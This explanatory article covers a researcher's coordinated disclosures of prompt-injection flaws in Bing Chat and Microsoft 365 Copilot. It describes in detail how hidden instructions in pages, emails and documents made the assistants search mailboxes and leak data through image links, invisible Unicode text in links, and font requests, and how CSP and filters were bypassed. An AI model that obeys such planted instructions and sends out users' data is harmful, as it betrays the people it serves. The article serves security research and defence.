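# Embrace The Red's disclosures on Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot

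## Microsoft's assistants, prompt injection and how flaws are reported

Embrace The Red is the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported flaws in Microsoft's AI assistants since 2023. In each, an attacker plants text where the assistant will read it, and the assistant then sends some of the user's private data to the attacker. Bing Chat leaked data through image links in 2023, Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked emails through invisible text in links in 2024, and in 2025 Rehberger reported new leaks through Copilot's HTML preview and its memory. Rehberger is a red teamer, someone who attacks an organisation's systems with its consent to find weak points. He built red teams at Microsoft and Uber and has worked as Red Team Director at Electronic Arts, according to his *Speaker Profile* on the events site of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

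### From Bing Chat to Copilot

Bing Chat was a chatbot attached to a search engine. Microsoft launched it in preview on February 7, 2023, together with new versions of Bing and the Edge browser, which Microsoft (2023) presented as "an AI copilot for the web". Bing Chat turned a user's question into search queries, read the results and wrote an answer with citations. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. In Edge, users could also open Bing Chat in a sidebar and let it read the page on screen.

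Microsoft used the name Bing Chat for nine months. On November 15, 2023, Microsoft executives Mehdi and Spataro (2023) told customers in *Furthering our AI ambitions* that Bing Chat and its business edition, Bing Chat Enterprise, would become Microsoft Copilot.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace product, separate from the consumer Copilot despite the shared name. Mehdi and Spataro priced it at $30 per user per month. It works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and draws on the Microsoft Graph, the layer that connects an organisation's emails, calendars, chats and documents. The consumer Copilot initially lacked this access. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, a 2024 help page, describes an assistant that drew only on the public web and any work material users supplied, for instance by pasting text or uploading a file.

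Microsoft 365 Copilot can read only what its user has permission to read, according to Microsoft. This keeps one employee's assistant out of another employee's mailbox, but it does not protect against an attacker who gains control of the assistant's behaviour, because the assistant then works with the victim's permissions.

Rehberger found the flaws when the consumer and workplace products still had separate apps. Microsoft began to merge those apps in August 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, Fortune), by which time Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats. On September 25 Microsoft announced a single Copilot app to replace them (Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*). Work and personal accounts stay separate inside the app, and Microsoft promises that data does not flow between them. But personal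 accounts can now connect to email, calendar and cloud storage as well, so the consumer assistant can also reach a good deal of private data.

### How indirect prompt injection works

All of these leaks depend on indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page, email or document, as if the user had given them. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that both attacks exploit programs that mix trusted and untrusted text.

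Suppose a worker asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. Below the invoice details, the email contains a sentence telling the assistant to look up the worker's latest password-reset message and send its text to a web address. The assistant's software fetches the email and joins it to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the worker's request. The model reads all of this as one long string of tokens, or fragments of words. The model is useful because it follows instructions in its input, but it has no dependable way to tell that the sentence in the email came from a stranger and the request for a summary came from the user.

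Developers can use the system prompt to tell a model to ignore instructions in emails, but this helps only some of the time, because the model's responses vary between runs and an attacker can rephrase the instructions in endless ways. Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and built the first demonstrations in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker does not type into the chat, whereas earlier researchers had mostly considered users who typed malicious prompts themselves. The attacker can leave instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email them to the victim. They can also plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

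Bing Chat was the team's main commercial target, and they attacked it through the Edge sidebar. They wrote instructions into HTML comments, parts of a page's code that browsers do not display, and tested them on local pages so that the public would not encounter them. In one session the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to extract the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify a method. A tester playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then turned the conversation to the user's plans and work, and asked whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website and an access code derived from the name. A user who followed the link and entered the code would have sent the name to the attacker.

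Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, a prompt meant to remove a model's restrictions. The same sort of prompt worked when it arrived through a web page, presumably because Microsoft's filter checked only the chat box. In most cases, the injected instructions also stayed in force for the rest of the conversation.

These demonstrations show that the attack could work on a live product, but not how often it would. Stealing the user's name also required the user to volunteer it and then follow a link. Greshake and colleagues tested attacks on email and memory in mock applications they had built, with prepared content and no connection to real systems. In one, an injected email made the assistant pass the injection on to the user's contacts. In another, the assistant saved part of the injection to its long-term memory, and the instructions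 took effect again in a later session when the user asked it to recall the last conversation. In 2025, Rehberger reported a memory attack of this kind on Microsoft's real products.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an injected instruction can lead to data theft only if the same system has three capabilities, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the supplier's email example, an assistant without access to the mailbox would not find the password-reset message, and without the supplier's email it would have no reason to look for one. If it had both but could not contact an outside server, the worker would get an odd summary, but the message would stay inside the company.

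The way the data leaves is the easiest of these to overlook, because it may not look like anything is being sent. When a browser loads an image, it requests the file from a web address, and that address can contain private data. Whoever runs the server can read the data in its logs. A link also works if the user clicks it.

In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Embrace The Red's write-up of a 2026 conference talk, Rehberger applies the test to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant has access to private data because it reads emails, chats and shared documents. It is also exposed to untrusted content, because anyone who can email the user or share a file can add text to what it reads. Copilot has both by default and would be of little use without them. Rehberger concludes that a vendor can realistically control only the route by which data leaves, because indirect prompt injection has no deterministic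 fix, meaning no rule that stops it every time.

Willison agrees in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of such cases, that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest capability to remove. Past fixes fit this view. By June 2025 Willison had counted attacks of this type on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Grok and about ten other products. Almost all the vendors had responded quickly, usually by closing the route the data took out.

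Closing every route by which data can leak is difficult. In 2025 Noma Security reported a leak in AgentForce, an assistant from the software company Salesforce. Salesforce had a Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule limiting the servers from which a browser may load a website's images, fonts and other resources. One domain that the policy allowed had expired. The researchers registered it and received customer data from the assistant. In May 2026 Willison described a comparable leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval, and images in those emails contacted outside servers when the user opened the emails.

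### Reporting a flaw to Microsoft

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and allows time for a fix before publishing, because publishing earlier would show attackers how to exploit it. Reports of flaws in Microsoft's products go to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which rates and tracks them. Microsoft (2023) describes this work with outside researchers as one way MSRC protects customers.

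MSRC opens a case, tries to reproduce the attack and rates it, and the product team writes the fix. Some reports earn the researcher a payment, or bounty. MSRC may also assign a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws. The process can be slow. According to Embrace The Red, MSRC confirmed that it could reproduce the main exploit in the 2026 write-up 27 days after Rehberger first reported it, and the fix was complete 20 weeks after that first report.

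Microsoft has run a bounty program for its AI assistants since October 12, 2023. It covers the consumer Copilot and Bing's AI search, while reports about related online services go to a separate Microsoft 365 program. Microsoft asks for clear, reproducible steps and forbids researchers from accessing data that is not their own, so they attack test accounts they set up themselves. A demonstration under these rules can prove that data could leak, but it can't show whether criminals had already found the same route.

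### The severity scale for AI flaws

In August 2023 MSRC extended its severity ratings to flaws specific to AI. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced the change and used the term "command injection" because, MSRC reasoned, getting words into a model's prompt is a vulnerability only if they substantially change what the model does. Severity depended on who was affected. An attacker who could mislead only their own chatbot was out of scope, and a manipulated answer that reached other users rated higher.

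The current scale uses the term prompt injection and draws finer distinctions, by the harm done and by how much the victim has to do. Microsoft sets out three cases:

| What the injection allows | What the victim must do | Microsoft's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or taking privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| The same | Some interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
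| Influencing or manipulating the model's output | Not specified | Content-related issue |

One row has "Content-related issue" where the others have a severity level. Microsoft handles such cases under its Responsible AI principles, outside the security ratings. An injection that makes Copilot give a false summary of a contract seems to belong in this category, however serious the mistake, as long as no data leaks and the assistant takes no action on the user's behalf.

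The scale that MSRC uses to rate reports like Rehberger's cites two works as references for prompt injection, Greshake et al. 2023 and his own "Rehberger 2023".

A flaw's rating affects both its priority and the reporter's reward. In its companion scale for online services, Microsoft promises always to prioritize important and critical flaws. Its AI bounty program pays $12,000 to $30,000 for a critical prompt injection, depending on the quality of the report, $4,000 to $12,000 for an important one, and nothing for one rated lower.

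The severity rating therefore depends heavily on what counts as user interaction, which the scale illustrates with clicks but does not define. Almost all attacks on an assistant require the victim to use it. Rehberger calls an exploit zero-click if the victim does nothing beyond using Copilot normally, for example by opening a shared document and typing a greeting. On a stricter reading, opening the document and starting the chat would count as interaction, and the same theft would be rated important instead of critical. MSRC also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so two reports that fit the same row of the table can still get different ratings.

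## 2023: Bing Chat leaked data through image links

In April 2023, two months after Bing Chat's launch, Rehberger found that text on a web page could make the chatbot send out private data without a click from the user. In this technique, called markdown image injection, the attacker gets an assistant to output an image link whose address contains private data. Browsers load images automatically, and loading the image sends the data. Greshake and colleagues had also used Bing Chat to steal a user's name, but their attack required the user to follow a link.

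### How an image link carries data

A language model produces only text, so chatbots use Markdown, a simple set of formatting marks, to add headings, links and images. The Markdown for an image is `![label](web address)`.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how the injected instructions make the model write an image link that points to the attacker's server, with private data added to the end of the address. The chat window converts the link into an HTML image tag, which tells the browser to request a picture from that address. The data reaches the server with the request, even if the server has no picture.

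Suppose a conversation contains the text "PIN 4821". Web addresses cannot contain plain spaces, so the attacker's instructions might tell the model to convert the text to base64, which represents any data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. "PIN 4821" becomes `UElOIDQ4MjE=`, and the model writes an image address on the attacker's server that ends in `logo.png?q=UElOIDQ4MjE=`. Web requests normally carry extra information after the question mark. The attacker copies the string from the server's log and decodes it. Anyone can decode base64 without a key, but a user who glanced at the address would probably not notice a PIN in it.

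### The Bing Chat demonstration

Rehberger built a test page with instructions for Bing Chat and, further down, a secret. When the user opened the page and began chatting, Bing Chat followed the instructions and printed a message that the injection had succeeded. Two conversation turns later, it wrote an image link whose address contained a base64 summary of the page and the conversation, about 200 characters long, along with the secret. Rehberger's screenshots show the data arriving at his server.

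He added the delay to show how completely an attacker could control the chatbot. The delay also made it harder to connect the leak to the page the user had opened.

In this first version, Bing Chat assembled the link piece by piece, starting with the exclamation mark. Rehberger later learned that he could give the model a full address with a blank to fill in, which made the attack easier to write. His demonstration displayed a notice that exfiltration was in progress, which a real attacker would leave out.

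Rehberger concluded that a comment or an advertisement was enough to steal other data from the same page. Websites that publish strangers' comments usually strip out code so that a commenter can't run a program in another visitor's browser. English instructions pass through such a filter because they are harmless to a browser. Bing Chat, however, read the comment together with the rest of the page, including anything the site showed only to the user. The attacker therefore didn't need to break into or control the website.

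An attacker could steal data from the open page and the conversation. Bing Chat in the Edge sidebar could use the page only if the user had turned on a setting called Page context, which Microsoft said they needed to do only once. Bing Chat had no direct access to the user's mailbox or files, but if the user was signed in to a website, the page might show private messages or account details. The attacker needed either a page that contained both the attacker's text and something worth stealing, or a user who went on to type something sensitive into the chat.

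### Samoilenko's ChatGPT finding

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, had discovered a similar leak in ChatGPT. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins*, Samoilenko made his discovery at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger made his own independently a few days later. Willison (2023) linked to Samoilenko's write-up on April 14 and called the method ingenious.

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described an attack that relied on copying and pasting. A malicious website added instructions to any text a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted the text into ChatGPT without noticing them. The instructions told ChatGPT to attach an image to its answer, with data from the chat in the image's address. Samoilenko made the image a single transparent pixel, so there was almost nothing to see. The instructions could also tell ChatGPT to attach an image to every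 later answer, and each one would send the user's latest message to the attacker.

Samoilenko reported that the same prompt sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and that earlier prompts and pieces of code were easy to extract, but passwords and access keys were very difficult. Rehberger did extract a secret in his Bing Chat demonstration, so this difficulty did not apply to every chatbot and prompt.

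Rehberger reported the ChatGPT leak to OpenAI on April 9. OpenAI replied that image rendering was a feature and that it planned no changes.

### Microsoft's fix

Microsoft treated the Bing Chat leak as a flaw. Rehberger reported it to MSRC on April 8, 2023, and learned on June 15 that Microsoft had fixed it. MSRC did not publish its severity scale for AI flaws until August. Rehberger rated such leaks "High" on CVSS, a widely used scoring system for security flaws.

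When he tried his old payloads again, they no longer worked. He noticed that Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy, which a website sends to the browser along with the page. According to W3C's draft web standard *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the browser checks each image address against the policy before it requests the image, and blocks the request if the address doesn't match an allowed source. The check has to happen before the request because the request itself contains the private data, which would already have leaked by the time the server replied.

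Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four addresses, all Bing's own, so it could still display pictures it created for users. An injected image link to an outside server would fail, and the server would receive nothing.

Rehberger said he did not know all the details of the fix and Microsoft might have taken other steps. His test domain also seemed to be on a Bing Chat blocklist, which might explain some of the failed retests. The policy is firmer evidence of a fix, because anyone can inspect it in the browser.

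Another advantage of a CSP is that the browser enforces it whatever the model writes. Microsoft has since adopted this general principle. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among the company's defences.

OpenAI took a different approach when it began fixing the ChatGPT leak in December 2023. Before ChatGPT's web app displayed an image, it checked with an OpenAI server whether the address was safe. Outsiders could not see how the server evaluated addresses, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check. An attacker could therefore still leak some text one character at a time, although slowly and more noticeably. The iPhone app did not yet have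 the check.

### What a Content Security Policy leaves open

A CSP does not stop the injection. After the fix, a comment on a web page could in principle still control Bing Chat's answers and mislead the user, even if it could no longer load an image from the attacker's server. W3C describes CSP as an extra layer that reduces the harm from injected content, and advises against relying on it as the first line of defence.

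Data can also leak through links that the user clicks, which a rule about images doesn't cover. An attacker can put the same encoded data in the address of an ordinary link and have the assistant present it as, say, a source or a login page. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, lists clickable links as a separate route and advises developers to avoid displaying links to untrusted domains as well as images from them. The advice about links is harder to follow for a search assistant, because its answers are supposed to link to other websites.

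Browsers make many other kinds of request, and each can carry data. W3C gives the example of a policy that bans all images, scripts and fonts but sets no default rule for everything else. A page under that policy can still send data out when the browser prefetches a resource (fetches it in advance). Data can leave through whichever kind of request the policy restricts least. In 2025, Rehberger got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a request for a font.

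Data can still leak if one of the allowed servers passes it on. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes such a case from September 2023. Google's chatbot Bard had the image flaw, but its CSP blocked images from Rehberger's server. The policy allowed a broad range of Google's own addresses, some of which could run Apps Script, small programs that any Google user can write. Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever arrived in the image address to a Google Doc. Bard then sent a user's chat history to the script, and the browser permitted the request because it went to Google.

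Rehberger reported the Bard flaw on September 19, and Google confirmed a month later that it was fixed. Google left the CSP unchanged and appeared to filter data out of image addresses instead.

Bing's servers later caused a similar problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that an allowed Bing address would fetch images from outside servers on request, and so passed stolen data to those servers. The main Bing site was also on Bing Chat's list of allowed sites in 2023, but the Varonis finding is about a different product and does not show that the earlier fix could be bypassed this way.

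### The same flaw in Azure AI Playground

On July 24, 2023, Rehberger notified Microsoft of another leak through image links, 39 days after the company told him about the Bing Chat fix. The leak was in Azure AI Playground, a Microsoft site for trying out language models. In the demonstration, an injected prompt made the model summarise the earlier conversation and put the summary in an image address. Rehberger's server received a name and a secret code from the chat.

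The playground could not yet fetch web pages, emails or other outside content, so the user had to paste in the malicious text. Rehberger therefore rated the flaw as medium, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, though he noted that people often paste untrusted text into such tools. He thought the malicious text might also arrive through the data used to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further for a particular task.

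Microsoft completed the fix on September 13, after 51 days. As far as Rehberger could tell, the site now inserted a space into the Markdown for an image, so the chat window showed it as text. This prevents the image from rendering at all, whereas Bing Chat's CSP restricts where images can come from. It would suit a testing site that has little need for pictures. But it works only if the filter catches all text that the chat window would turn into an image, while a CSP applies no matter how an image was added to the page.

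In 2026, Embrace The Red credited Microsoft as the first vendor to acknowledge and address this kind of leak. Other companies followed, and by the end of 2024 Rehberger had reported it in at least eleven products, including Anthropic's Claude, Discord and several Google services. Another was GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* notes that GitHub stopped the leak by disabling images from untrusted domains.

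## 2024: Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked emails through invisible text in links

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search its user's emails and documents, whereas Bing Chat had access only to the conversation and the page on screen, so an injected instruction could reach far more data in Copilot. In February 2024, Rehberger showed Microsoft that one malicious email could make Copilot find other emails, copy their text into a link as invisible characters, and ask the user to click the link. He had also noticed that Copilot's access to workplace data lets an attacker target an injection at one person.

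### One email, three answers

Copilot has its user's name, job title and manager available when it answers a request. An attacker can't see those details, but instructions in an email can refer to them. This makes conditional prompt injection possible, in which the injected instructions take effect only for a certain user or situation. Rehberger compares it to `whoami`, a command intruders often run first on a compromised computer to find out whose account they control.

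In March 2024, Rehberger described a test of the idea in Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?* He sent himself and two friends the same email, mostly a biography of Albert Einstein, with a separate instruction for each recipient by name. On a video call, all three had Copilot analyse the email, using the versions built into Edge and Teams. Rehberger's Copilot introduced itself as "Copirate" and offered to help. One friend got only a message denying access. The other got a summary with emojis that replaced the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology with the University of Washington, but still placed it in Zurich.

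All three instructions worked, but Rehberger shows only one result per person and notes that language models follow instructions most of the time, not always. He also left the instructions in plain view. A real attacker could hide them, for instance in white text, and make them take effect only when the chief executive opens the email. Everyone else, including a security team checking the message, would then see an ordinary summary. The condition can also depend on the request, with one instruction for summaries and another for translations.

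Microsoft replied that the issue did not require immediate servicing. Rehberger had expected this, since he had contacted the company only to raise awareness and thought it could do little without a reliable fix for prompt injection. The reply fits Microsoft's current severity scale, which treats an altered summary as a content issue as long as no data leaks. It fits less well with the scale Microsoft announced in August 2023, which rated an issue as more severe when a manipulated answer reached someone other than the attacker.

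### From a planted email to the rest of the mailbox

By the time Rehberger published that test, Microsoft was already working on a more serious report. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the exploit, which began with a malicious email or shared document. Ordinary use of Copilot could trigger it. In one version, the injected instructions took effect when the user asked Copilot for a document's key points. Copilot could also find a planted document on its own while searching for material to answer a question.

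Rehberger was surprised that the instructions could make Copilot search for more emails and documents, though not that Copilot followed them. Search is one of Copilot's tools, which are functions that the assistant's software offers to the model. The model writes a request for a tool, and the software runs it and adds the results to the text that the model reads. The same thing happens when a user asks Copilot to find last week's budget email. In the attack, the instruction to search came from the malicious email, and Copilot ran the search without asking the user first.

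This is automatic tool invocation, which Rehberger compares to request forgery. In that older attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The request runs with the visitor's permissions, just as Copilot's search ran with the victim's.

Copilot's search let an attacker go after anything the victim had permission to read, not only what was already in the chat. The attacker still had to tell Copilot what to look for, and in one example Rehberger gave the title of an email he had prepared. But many useful searches need no inside knowledge. In another test, Copilot followed instructions in an email it was analysing and searched for login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

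Rehberger still had to get the data out. Microsoft had blocked the image route in Bing Chat the year before, so he used a clickable link. Copilot attached the text of the stolen email to an address on his server, displayed the link and reminded the user to click it for details. Clicking it sent the whole address, including the email text, to the server.

### How ASCII smuggling hides text

For Copilot, Rehberger hid email text in links using ASCII smuggling, which means writing text in Unicode Tags characters. These correspond to ordinary letters but are usually invisible on screen. Base64, which he had used against Bing Chat, disguises the words but leaves a long string of letters and digits visible, which would normally make a link look odd.

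Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, or code point, written in hexadecimal (base 16). ASCII is an older set of 128 characters that covers unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, and Unicode kept its numbering. The Tags characters occupy a separate range, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, and Grasso explains in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that they follow the same order as ASCII. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to an ASCII character's code point gives the code point of its invisible counterpart. The letter H is U+0048, so its counterpart is U+E0048.

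Web addresses cannot contain such a character directly, so software converts it to four bytes and writes each byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. The invisible H becomes `%F3%A0%81%88`, which takes 12 characters. "PIN 4821" has eight characters, including the space, so it adds 96 to the address, compared with 12 in base64. A 500-character email would add 6,000. To read the message, the attacker reverses the conversion and subtracts E0000 from each code.

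The user can't see the hidden text in the chat, where the link looks short and ordinary, but may notice something wrong with the address when hovering over the link. Rehberger also found that other kinds of link could carry hidden text, including one that opens a new email to the attacker, and that some email programs would send the hidden text.

According to Robust Intelligence's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup January 2024* (2024), Unicode introduced the Tags characters to attach invisible labels to text, and their only legitimate use now is in certain flag emojis. Most programs therefore don't display them, but language models can often read them. In Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, Rehberger attributes this to the characters' apparent presence in the models' training data.

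Riley Goodside, another security researcher, discovered that models obey instructions written in invisible characters. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* dates his post to January 11, 2024. In the demonstration, a user pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT, and an invisible instruction in it made ChatGPT generate an image. Rehberger credits Kai Greshake, who led the 2023 work on indirect prompt injection, with later finding that models can also write in invisible characters. Together, the two findings let an attacker hide both the instructions going into a model and the data coming out. Rehberger coined the name ASCII smuggling and built a tool that encodes and decodes the invisible text.

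He pointed out that the technique also weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve what an assistant does. People can't properly judge text if part of it is invisible to them. In the Copilot attack, the user gave this kind of approval by clicking the link without knowing what it contained.

### The stolen sales figures and login codes

Rehberger gave MSRC two demonstrations of the complete attack. Copilot put sales figures into a link in one and Slack login codes in the other. He recovered both with his decoding tool.

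The sales figures were valuable as soon as the attacker had them. The codes were for multi-factor authentication, in which a user proves their identity in more than one way. These codes usually expire quickly, so the attacker would need the victim to click the link soon after the code arrived, and might also need a password.

The malicious email included a short greeting already converted to invisible Tags characters, so it did not rely on Copilot knowing how to write them. Models often imitate examples in their input, and Rehberger added this one to improve Copilot's encoding. An attacker could limit the attack to one person by adding a condition like those in the Einstein email, but the theft did not require one.

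He called the exploit reliable but didn't give a success rate or the number of attempts. The demonstrations showed that a stranger's email could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and hide the results in a link, which the victim only had to click for the data to leak. They didn't measure how many real users would click.

### Two reports and two responses

On January 17, 2024, six days after Goodside's post, Rehberger reported to Microsoft that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, the invisible-text technique. He had not yet worked out the full attack. MSRC closed the case the next day as low severity. Rehberger objected that same day that the severity would not be low if the flaw were part of an exploit chain, but he got no response.

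On February 10, Rehberger opened a new case with a working demonstration of sales data theft, and Microsoft started an internal case three days later. That demonstration was apparently enough to make Microsoft reconsider, since he did not share the one that stole login codes until March 14. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* suggests instead that the theft of login codes helped persuade Microsoft.

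MSRC's low rating is defensible based on the January report alone. The 2023 scale tied severity to how the product used the manipulated response, and invisible characters in an answer don't send data anywhere by themselves. They also weren't essential to the later theft, since a link with visible base64 would have carried the same data, but they made a user more likely to click.

Rehberger's objection is equally valid for the complete attack. By November 2024, Microsoft was using a severity scale that rated data theft requiring a click as "important", one level below "critical". Rehberger did not publish Microsoft's rating for the February report, so it is unclear whether MSRC applied the same reasoning to it.

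The two positions are compatible, because one is about a component and the other is about the attack built from it. Microsoft's handling is harder to defend than its rating. MSRC closed the case within a day and did not answer when Rehberger warned about an exploit chain, so he had to build the chain himself and report it again 23 days later. A researcher with less time or interest might not have continued.

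The rest of the disclosure went more smoothly, but slowly. On April 8 Rehberger told Microsoft he planned to present the exploit at HackSpaceCon, a security conference. Microsoft asked for time until the end of May to finish and roll out a fix, and he agreed to leave the exploit out of his talk. In mid-May MSRC told him the team was still working on a comprehensive fix.

Rehberger's exploit had stopped working by July 2, which was 143 days after the February report. He dates the fix to July, but it may have come earlier, because he learned of it when his own test failed. At the end of July Microsoft asked to review a draft of his blog post, and on August 22 it raised no concerns. He presented the attack on August 24 at HITCON, a hacker conference in Taiwan, and published the post on August 26.

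### What changed in Copilot

Rehberger had recommended three changes, each of which would stop the attack at a different step. Copilot should not interpret or display Tags characters. It should not use tools automatically while prompt injection has no fix. Ideally, it should also not display clickable links, because attackers can use them for phishing as well as data theft.

Filtering out Tags characters would affect users the least of these fixes, since they would lose little beyond a few flag emojis. It would also give the least protection, because an attacker could go back to visible encoding. Asking the user before every search would protect the mailbox but make the assistant tedious to use. Removing links would stop this particular theft however the attacker encoded the data.

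The only change Rehberger could see was that Copilot had apparently stopped displaying the links some months before he published. His exploits from January and February had also stopped working, though prompt injection was still possible. He could not tell which of his recommendations Microsoft had followed. He asked MSRC to share details of the fix so that other companies could learn from it, but got no answer.

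Links may not fully explain the leak, because Microsoft had been removing some of them before it received the full exploit. Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* describes a similar leak in an Amazon assistant, which Amazon fixed in December 2023 by replacing web addresses with a short notice. Rehberger mentions there that Microsoft 365 Chat, Copilot's chat interface, was doing much the same and citing privacy. Willison (2024) linked to the post on January 19, three weeks before Rehberger reported a theft that depended on a clickable link. The earlier measure must have missed some links or some parts of the product, or Microsoft had relaxed it, but Rehberger does not say which.

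Later evidence supports his observation that Microsoft restricted links. Cato Networks (2025) reports that Copilot removed ordinary links to outside websites before the user could click them, although Aim Labs had found a gap in the filter.

### Microsoft's account of its defences

In July 2025 MSRC published a general explanation of how Microsoft protects its assistants. Microsoft credits Rehberger with reporting the leak through Markdown images and says it blocked the technique. It also says that it looks for variants of each flaw researchers report, and that it took "similar steps" against other ways of sending data out, including "the generation of certain untrusted links".

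The last phrase may refer to the 2024 fix, since it matches what Rehberger saw and his report was about Copilot's links. But Microsoft does not mention the 2024 exploit or specify which products or links it means, or when it made the change. It names non-printing Unicode characters as a way to hide instructions but describes no filter for them.

Microsoft classes its defences as probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some attempts, because a language model's output is partly random. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does.

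Most attempts to stop the injection itself are probabilistic. One is Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The software might insert a special character between the words of an email, or convert the whole email to base64, and tell the model to ignore any instructions in text marked this way. The model usually does so, but is not guaranteed to. Another is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques, which can miss new ones. Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to defeat such defences, and released the more than 370,000 prompts it collected.

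Microsoft designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and it prefers deterministic defences where it can use them. For example, a company can label sensitive files and set a policy that prevents Copilot from summarising them. A malicious email can't override this policy, because software outside the model enforces it. Microsoft's researchers have also developed FIDES, which aims to provide a similar guarantee for AI agents by controlling how information can move through the system.

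Blocking links can also be deterministic, but the guarantee covers only links that the software recognises as untrusted. The gap that Aim Labs found shows how an attacker can use a link that the developers did not consider, even when the code handles the links it recognises as intended.

Where neither kind of defence is enough, Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft did not require consent for searches. Embrace The Red shows that in the attacks Rehberger began reporting in October 2025, injected text again made Copilot search a user's email without asking.

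## 2025 to 2026: Copilot's HTML preview and memory opened new leaks

In October 2025 Rehberger reported a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click, whereas in the 2024 attack the stolen email reached the attacker only if the victim clicked a link. The new leak was possible because Copilot could now display web pages inside the chat, and the browser would contact outside servers to load parts of them. He filed five reports with MSRC over a few weeks. Some concerned Copilot's new memory, where an attacker could leave an instruction that remained active after the conversation ended.

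### A web page inside the chat

In September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could preview HTML, the code behind web pages, within the conversation. He had wondered whether one of Copilot's document tools could display HTML, but the preview was a separate feature.

At first the preview looked hard to exploit. Copilot removed image tags, so when Rehberger asked for a page with a heading and a picture from his server, only the heading appeared. Copilot also showed the page's code by default, so the user had to switch to the preview.

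Besides image tags, a page can request outside files through style sheets, which set its colours, backgrounds and typefaces. A style sheet can give a web address for a background image or a font. Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page with every method it could come up with for loading an outside resource, and the background image got past the filter. He found the font method through more attempts of this kind. Either address can carry private data, as Bing Chat's image links did.

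Opening the preview was easier. Rehberger added an instruction to the injected text to show the preview when Copilot had finished. He calls this approach naive, but it worked reliably.

### Stealing an email with a greeting

In the main demonstration, the victim opens a Word document someone shared with them and types "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot follows instructions in the document and searches the victim's mailbox for an email with the subject "The Code", again without asking first. It then writes a web page that requests a font from Rehberger's server, with the email's text in the font's address, and opens the preview. The browser requests the font, and Rehberger reads the email in the request.

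Embrace The Red shows the attack working in desktop Word, Word Online and Excel. Rehberger had prepared the email himself and knew its subject, though his 2024 search for Slack login codes had not required him to know an email's subject. He says Teams messages and anything else the user could read were exposed in the same way, but the walkthrough covers only an email.

The preview appeared on the victim's screen. An attentive user might have wondered why a greeting had produced a web page, but by then the browser had probably sent the request.

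### Why the Content Security Policy did not stop it

Copilot's pages had a CSP, the kind of rule that had protected Bing Chat since 2023, and it blocked background images from servers not on the allowed list. But Copilot runs inside many Microsoft sites, including Word Online, Excel Online and SharePoint, and each site sends the browser its own policy. The same injected page could therefore fail in one application and work in another. Rehberger realised this on October 20, four days after his first report.

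Some of the lists were also long, while Bing Chat's had four addresses. The Copilot policies allowed addresses under azureedge.net, where Microsoft's customers could also host their own content. The policies also included servers for internal testing and pre-production versions. Some entries contained employees' usernames, and Rehberger suspected that individual employees had added their own domains.

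He planned to map the policies and look for a weak entry in each, but the font rule made this unnecessary. It was looser than the image rule and let the browser contact his own server from many of the applications with Copilot.

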